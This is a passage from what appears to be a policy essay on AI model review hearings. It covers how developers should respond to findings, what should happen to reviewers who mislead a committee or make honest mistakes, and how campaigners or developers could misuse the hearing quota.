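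The developer should see the finding about a week in advance and have a chance to answer it at the hearing. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend letting companies correct factual errors in audits without influencing the conclusions. The developer should not be able to delay the hearing by disputing the finding, since it could dispute almost any finding until the model was on sale.

Reviewers who knowingly mislead a committee should lose the right to call hearings for several years, but those who make honest mistakes should not. In the example with 40 concerns, two-thirds of the flags turn out not to be serious even though the reviewers are honest, so punishing every false alarm would soon leave nobody willing to raise a concern.

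Campaigners who want to halt AI development might use every hearing to repeat the same general argument. Requiring a specific finding would prevent most of this. A campaign group with such a finding should be as welcome as anyone else, just as Which? was with its complaint about insurance.

Developers could also misuse the quota, and this might be harder to notice. If friendly reviewers filled all four hearings with mild complaints, the committee would meet its obligations without anyone mentioning the missing test. The reviewers should therefore publish their full ranked list, except details that would help an attacker, so that outsiders can see which findings did not get a hearing.
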